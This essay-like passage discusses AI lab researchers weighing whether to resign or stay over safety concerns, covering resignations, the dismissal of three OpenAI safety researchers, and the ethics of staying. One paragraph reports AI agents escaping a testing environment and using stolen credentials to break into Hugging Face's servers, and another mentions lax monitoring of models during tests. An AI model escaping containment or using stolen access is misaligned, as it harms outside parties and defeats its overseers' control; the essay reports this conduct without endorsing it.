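Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. He had worked on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users and on whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Griffin's *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?* quotes his warning that the world is in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from several connected crises. Sharma gave few specifics. He wanted to explore a poetry degree, practise "courageous speech" and become invisible for a while.

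The passages that Griffin quotes read like the words of a man who felt he could no longer live by his values in that job. They don't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong, although newspapers treated his departure as an alarm about something he had seen. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that an OpenAI researcher left in the same week over ethical concerns, and that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology well.

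Jacob Coxon was much more pointed when he resigned on 8 September. He had worked on capabilities rather than safety, researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. In the thread announcing his departure, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that companies could agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

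According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He was worried instead about what it would do under pressure to race, which complicates the story of a whistleblower exposing misconduct. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

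### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

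Two people can agree that a company has no plan for superintelligence and still disagree about whether one more person inside would help find one, so neither man is necessarily a hypocrite. Their jobs also differed, since Hubinger is paid to look for the missing plan and Coxon was paid to make the models more capable.

Many others have objected without leaving. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. It resembles Szilard's petition, but Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI also signed it, so a junior researcher took little risk by adding her name. Signing also didn't commit anyone to slowing down, so she could sign and keep training larger models. It may still help her to learn that hundreds of colleagues share a worry she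 had thought was hers alone.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Some objections carry more risk. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the background. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July and brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

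OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company, each had broken the rules more than once and the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. An internal memo stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

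The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that someone told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

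Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty Democratic members of Congress asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal.

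Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people also use them for ordinary privacy, and their deletion removes the evidence that could settle the matter. The two accounts could both be partly true. Someone doing honest safety work can still break a rule about information, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

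The effect on those who remain depends more on what they believe happened than on what did happen. Korbak and colleagues fear that the people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. This is plausible, but no survey has tested it, and the three have an obvious interest in the claim. They also write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, a careful employee could not have been sure what the rules allowed and would have had good reason to say less.

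### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these choices their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is leaving an organisation one is unhappy with, and voice is trying to change it from within. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, which gives them time to try voice. Sharma and Rotblat chose exit and said little that discredited their employers. Szilard chose voice. Coxon spoke out as he left, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

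Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, and the company then has fewer critics. But voice also depends on the possibility of exit. If a manager knows that a researcher will never resign, he can let her object at every meeting without changing anything.

Hirschman thought that American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government were cast by their colleagues as official dissenters. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty, and their colleagues could feel that they had heard both sides without having to listen, since they already knew what the dissenters would say. A safety team could end up in the same role. If a tester has objected to four releases and all four went ahead unchanged, she should ask whether her objections have become a routine step before launch.

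He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A customer who dislikes a restaurant can eat elsewhere, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. Resigning may end her complicity, but she will still be afraid and will know less about how things are going.

### The case for staying

Frightened employees who stay usually give reasons like these:

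1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not I work on it.
2. From inside, I can make it safer.
3. If I left, my replacement would care less about safety.
4. So I do more good by staying.

One resignation will almost never stop a technology. The atomic bomb was finished without Rotblat. The same is true of each of the 1,171 people who signed the statement on pacing, but it would not be true if they all resigned together. Coxon asks researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions. The inevitability of AI is at best a reason to expect little from leaving quietly. It doesn't justify staying quiet or doing work whose main effect is to make AI arrive sooner.

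Whether an insider can make AI safer depends on whether anyone acts on what she finds. Constantin describes a letter in which lawmakers said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. But insiders such as Korbak helped METR investigate the break-in, which outsiders could hardly have done alone. A researcher can judge her own case by the decisions her work has changed. She should also consider whether her presence makes the company look safer than it is.

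If an employee stays because her replacement would do less good, her staying adds only the difference between them. Suppose she does 10 units of good a year and her replacement would do 7, so staying adds 3. If she could do 6 units at an outside evaluator, where the next-best candidate would do 4, moving would add 2, so she should stay. But if her replacement at the company would do 9, staying adds only 1, and she should go. The more easily the company could replace her, the less good she does by staying, so people who stress that they are replaceable can't also take credit for everything they achieve. She may also overestimate the good she does by staying, because it is very easy to imagine one's replacement as careless.

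Some philosophers think that comparing outcomes isn't enough to decide whether to take such a job. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that George might still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions and can't treat their deepest convictions as just another factor to weigh. An AI researcher who agrees with Williams could accept every premise of the argument for staying and still have good reason to leave. Researchers who disagree with him may stay, but may feel guilty even if they think staying is right.

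### Money and slowly moving standards

Pay makes the case for staying look better than it is. A researcher with $1 million in shares that vest next June will find arguments for waiting until July more convincing than she otherwise would. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, as Huamani notes, which gives staff another reason to wait. The arguments for waiting may still be right. To test them, she could ask what she would advise a friend who had the same job on an ordinary salary and no shares.

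Not everyone who stays is rich. A researcher on an American H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job, so it would be unfair to read her silence as agreement.

Standards can also slip so slowly that nobody notices. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, they treated a little more damage as acceptable. In experiments Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published in 2009, people asked to approve others' estimates were more likely to approve inflated ones if the inflation had grown in small steps.

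An AI company could lower its safety standards gradually in the same way. It might release one model after twelve safety tests, the next after eleven because a machine had failed, and a third after nine because eleven had been fine. A tester who compared each release only with the one before would never see a large change.

The case for staying is therefore strongest for someone who does safety work, can point to decisions she has changed and has somewhere else to go. It is weak for someone who mainly makes models more capable and hopes to have influence later. Hubinger's position is closer to the first, and Coxon's was closer to the second.

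### What might help

She could write down in advance what would make her leave. Rotblat in effect had such a condition, since he was there to deter a German bomb and left soon after learning that there would be none. A useful condition names an event that she could not easily explain away. For example, "if the company releases a model after its own testers report that a promised safeguard is missing" is much better than "if the company stops caring about safety", which is too vague. She should copy out the present wording of the promise, because companies revise their policies, and give a dated copy to a friend. If she later wants to relax the condition, she has to explain to the friend what has changed.

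The evidence for this is indirect. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals (d = 0.65). Those goals were mostly ones like exercising or finishing a task. Such a plan does spare a person from repeatedly reconsidering whether to quit, but nobody has tested whether it helps her give up a well-paid job or makes her feel better.

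There is stronger evidence for protected ways to dissent, because the English hospital study linked distress to doubts about whether anyone would act on safety concerns. A channel that nobody answers would probably not help. Since 1971, the US State Department has had a Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can object to policy without reprisal and expect a reply from senior staff. The reply matters even though the policy seldom changes. An AI company could promise a written answer within a set time, for example two weeks, and before any planned release.

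A 2025 California law also protects some employees of large AI developers from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. It also doesn't give anyone a general right to talk to journalists or to a friend at another organisation.

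Talking to outside evaluators could help a worried researcher find out whether her fear is reasonable, because an evaluator with access to the same model has no shares in the company. No study has looked at whether such contact relieves distress, and the OpenAI cases show that it can lead to her dismissal if she and her employer disagree about the rules. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. Until an employee has such rules in writing, she would be wise to get approval by email for each new kind of contact and to keep the conversation on systems the company allows.

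An adviser with no stake in the company is the easiest of these to arrange, although there is no direct evidence that having one helps. A researcher's colleagues lose something if she leaves, and friends at a rival company or in a campaign against AI may gain something. A retired scientist, a former colleague who has sold her shares or a sensible relative might be a better choice. The researcher can't share confidential details, but the adviser seldom needs them to notice that her reason for staying changes from year to year.

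Psychologists have begun to test treatments for lasting guilt. In a trial published in 2022, Sonya Norman and colleagues gave 145 American veterans with guilt from their deployments either six sessions of therapy aimed at guilt or supportive counselling. The guilt therapy reduced guilt and PTSD symptoms more. But the veterans' deployments were over. For a researcher who still works on the models she fears, treatment for past guilt may not help much until she has decided whether to stay.
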